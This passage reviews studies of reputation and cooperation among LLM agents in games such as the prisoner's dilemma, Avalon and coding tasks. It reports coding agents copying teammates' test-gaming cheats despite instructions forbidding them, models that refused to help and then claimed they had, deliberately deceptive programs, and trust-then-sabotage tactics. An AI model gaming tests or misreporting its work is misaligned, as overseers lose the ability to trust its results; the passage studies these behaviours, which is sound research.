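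Zhu and colleagues added two agents who always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair because they compared the gossip with their own experience. When donors could also report on themselves, weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had, which hurt them in the long run.

In another test, each message was only a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told what the digits meant, and several models did worse than with full messages even when they were told. In Kandori's theory, a simple label is enough, but all the agents already know the rule behind it.

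Messages helped in this experiment, while extra history did not help in CoopEval. One explanation is that a message contains the judgment of someone who was there, whereas the reader of a long history has to work out who was at fault. If so, a log of disputes would be more useful if it included an arbitrator's findings. But other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. CoopEval mixed different models in one population, which gave its agents more reason to doubt their partners, and its games were short, so they had less to gain from future cooperation.

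### Whether agents care about their own record

An agent has a reputational stake only if it cares how its own record will look. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately from how agents treat others' records. It tested five small open models: three that reason at length before answering (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Olmo-3-7B) and two ordinary chat models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

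Each model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the chat models 37 points more often. In half of the trials, the prompt stated that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half it stated that the choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 12 points more often when told their choice would be public, and the chat models 4 points more often.

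The models' choices depended much more on a stranger's record than on their own. A firm's agent with these habits would choose its counterparts carefully but make concessions in public with little regard for later readers. The test may understate the influence of a model's own record, because each trial ended after one round and a good record never benefited the model.

When their choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes cheated strangers with a perfect score more often than strangers with a score of 4. This is a small sign that a good record can also make an agent a target for cheating.

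Jung and colleagues also tested a form of extortion. The models played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or extortionate. The extortionate ones cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other side, while keeping most of the gains for themselves. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 points less with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones, though the gap was 53 points for Qwen and only 2 for Olmo. Their matches against extortionists mostly ended with both sides cheating, which hurts both, much like a dispute after one side refuses the other's demands.

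The chat models treated the two kinds of program much the same. Llama even cooperated more with the extortionists than with the other programs, and was more likely to cooperate after being cheated than after mutual cooperation. An extortionist could use a log to identify an agent like this as one that gives in to extortion.

### Trusting a name when the role has changed

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied reputation in the board game Avalon, where most players are good and a few are secretly evil. The players choose teams for a series of missions, and an evil player on a team can sabotage the mission. Five agents running GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each time. After each game, all the roles were revealed, and each agent wrote private notes on the others to read before the next game.

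The agents used these notes and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted words such as "trustworthy" in the notes up to game 20 and compared the two players with the best reputations to the two with the worst. Over the next 30 games, the first pair were on 150 approved teams, 46% more than the second pair's 103.

It isn't clear that this trust made sense. Roles were random, so a player who was good in the last game was no more likely to be good in the next. All five agents also ran the same model. Bob was called "straightforward" in the notes 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, so a player could earn a good reputation just by drawing good roles. Some agents noticed the problem, and one warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had now drawn an evil role.

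This resembles the shop that keeps its agent's name and ratings but changes its instructions. The agents had good reason to know that the "instructions" changed each game, but they still favored familiar names. In separate games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games when agents had memories and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Memory may have helped the good players a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

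Agents with higher reasoning effort also managed their reputations better. Evil players let early missions succeed, to win trust before sabotaging a later one, in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 five-player games at low effort. The sample of 12 games is small, but the tactic matters because it makes a clean record dangerous to trust when the stakes rise.

### Reading a counterpart's program

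There is less evidence on whether agents can use policies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand the programs they read. They asked each model to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with random characters, so it was evidently following the logic and not just recognizing a famous strategy by its name. Reasoning mattered a great deal for smaller models. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it worked through the code first. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

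Reading programs with 88% accuracy would be useful in the claims example but wouldn't replace the log. With the tough and soft firms from the inspection example, a claimant who misreads programs 12% of the time would make no demand of a firm whose program looks tough, even after seeing one payment in its log, but would make a demand after seeing two.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received the opponent's code as input and played ten rounds. Between matches, the agents saw the opponent's last program and the results, and could rewrite their own. They did this ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where two players collect colored coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color.

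After the first match, the agents read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and only about 10% of the new programs showed no reaction to it. But the programs examined the opponent's code mainly in the first match, and later relied more on the opponent's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up as versions of tit for tat.

When these agents have both a readable policy and a history, they increasingly rely on the history. This suggests that agents can prefer a simple rule based on past conduct to analyzing unfamiliar code, even when they are able to analyze it. It doesn't refute the claim that a policy makes the past unnecessary, because ten rounds against the same opponent give tit for tat time to work.

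Some agents had instructions to deceive when this would raise their score. They were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead its reader, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. In simulated populations, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents that maximized their own score came to dominate in the coin game. The programs were all short pieces of Python, which are much easier to read than the trained network that writes them.

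CoopEval's mediators and contracts spare agents most of this work. A mediator is in effect a policy that all agents can read but not overrule. In the mediator games, the two versions of Gemini scored about 0.86, but GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to hand its decision over to the mediator.

Contracts go further by changing the payoffs. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they sign a contract requiring anyone who cheats to pay the other 2, a lone cheater ends up with 1 and the other player with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's choice from a log or a program.

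The agents had to invent such contracts themselves and vote on them. In the three-player game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation a best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time, but one good proposal was usually enough because the other agents voted for it.

The simulation enforced every contract automatically, but real agents would need somebody to hold the money and decide who had cheated, as with deposits. The high score also doesn't mean that agents able to make binding agreements will always use them to cooperate. Contracts can also be used to avoid cooperating, like the bond that commits the firm to refusing every claim.

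### A record as an example to follow

In all the economic models, a log entry is evidence about the agent it describes. A reader might also use the entry as a guide to how to behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be among coding agents, based on 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

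Other versions of the experiment changed what the record said about the cheat:

- When a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.
- A warning in the team chat reduced cheating to 20% if the record didn't label the cheat, but only to 82% if the record had accepted it.

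Community enforcement relies on people learning from the punishment of others. Here, most agents copied conduct recorded as punished. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

A log full of payments could show claimants whom to approach. If agents copy examples because they take them as permission, the log could also lead other firms' agents to pay, and a log of successful threats could encourage threats. Hiding names wouldn't fully prevent this copying. When Vaid showed agents working alone a cheat without saying who wrote it, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. If agents copy examples because they learn a method from them, the effect may be weaker in disputes,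 since an agent doesn't need an example to know how to pay.

The agents in these experiments were also teammates and weren't bargaining. The effect didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but on the next, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

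### Threats, prompts and older models

The argument about shared logs concerns an agent that decides whether to give in to a threat while knowing that later counterparts will read what it did, and none of the experiments above tests this case. Jung and colleagues come closest, but their extortion matches left no record for anyone else, and their test of public choices involved no extortion. The experiments show that agents can respond to records and that publicity can make them more cooperative, but not that an agent with 1,000 future readers would refuse a demand it would meet in private.

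*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses scenarios in which an agent can give in to a threat or ignore it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent threatens another to win its approval, and agents that refuse usually point out the threat and call it irrelevant.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is more relevant to reputation because its models faced each other over several turns of a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude usually carried out its threats, so its opponents couldn't dismiss the next one. But when Claude played against itself, each side had reason to believe the other's threats, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. This is only one pairing in one simulation, but it fits the theory that conflict can get worse when both sides have a reputation for toughness.

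Small changes in wording also affect the results. Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding the models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 points, while the chat model they tested didn't improve. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even with an empty record. Ellawela warns that different prompts might have produced different reputations.

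Training can also change how much an agent cooperates. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game, and its cooperation when 80 rounds were visible rose by 15 to 79 points in all four games. An owner or developer can therefore change how much weight an agent gives to later encounters, possibly without meaning to. A test of one configuration is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

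Many of the models are also old or small. RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o mini, which helped strangers 36% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' game when it had nothing to gain. The larger GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of CoopEval's plain games, where the newer models almost always cheated. Jung and colleagues used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than companies would probably use for serious negotiations.

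Newer reasoning models seem to follow incentives more closely, which would make them more like the rational players in economic models. Zhu and colleagues found this when they varied how much the future counted. But CoopEval's reasoning models had similar incentives and still made poor use of reputation, so better reasoning may not be enough for agents to use reputation well. A developer's next model may also behave differently from its last. In Vaid's paper, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, but a study it cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
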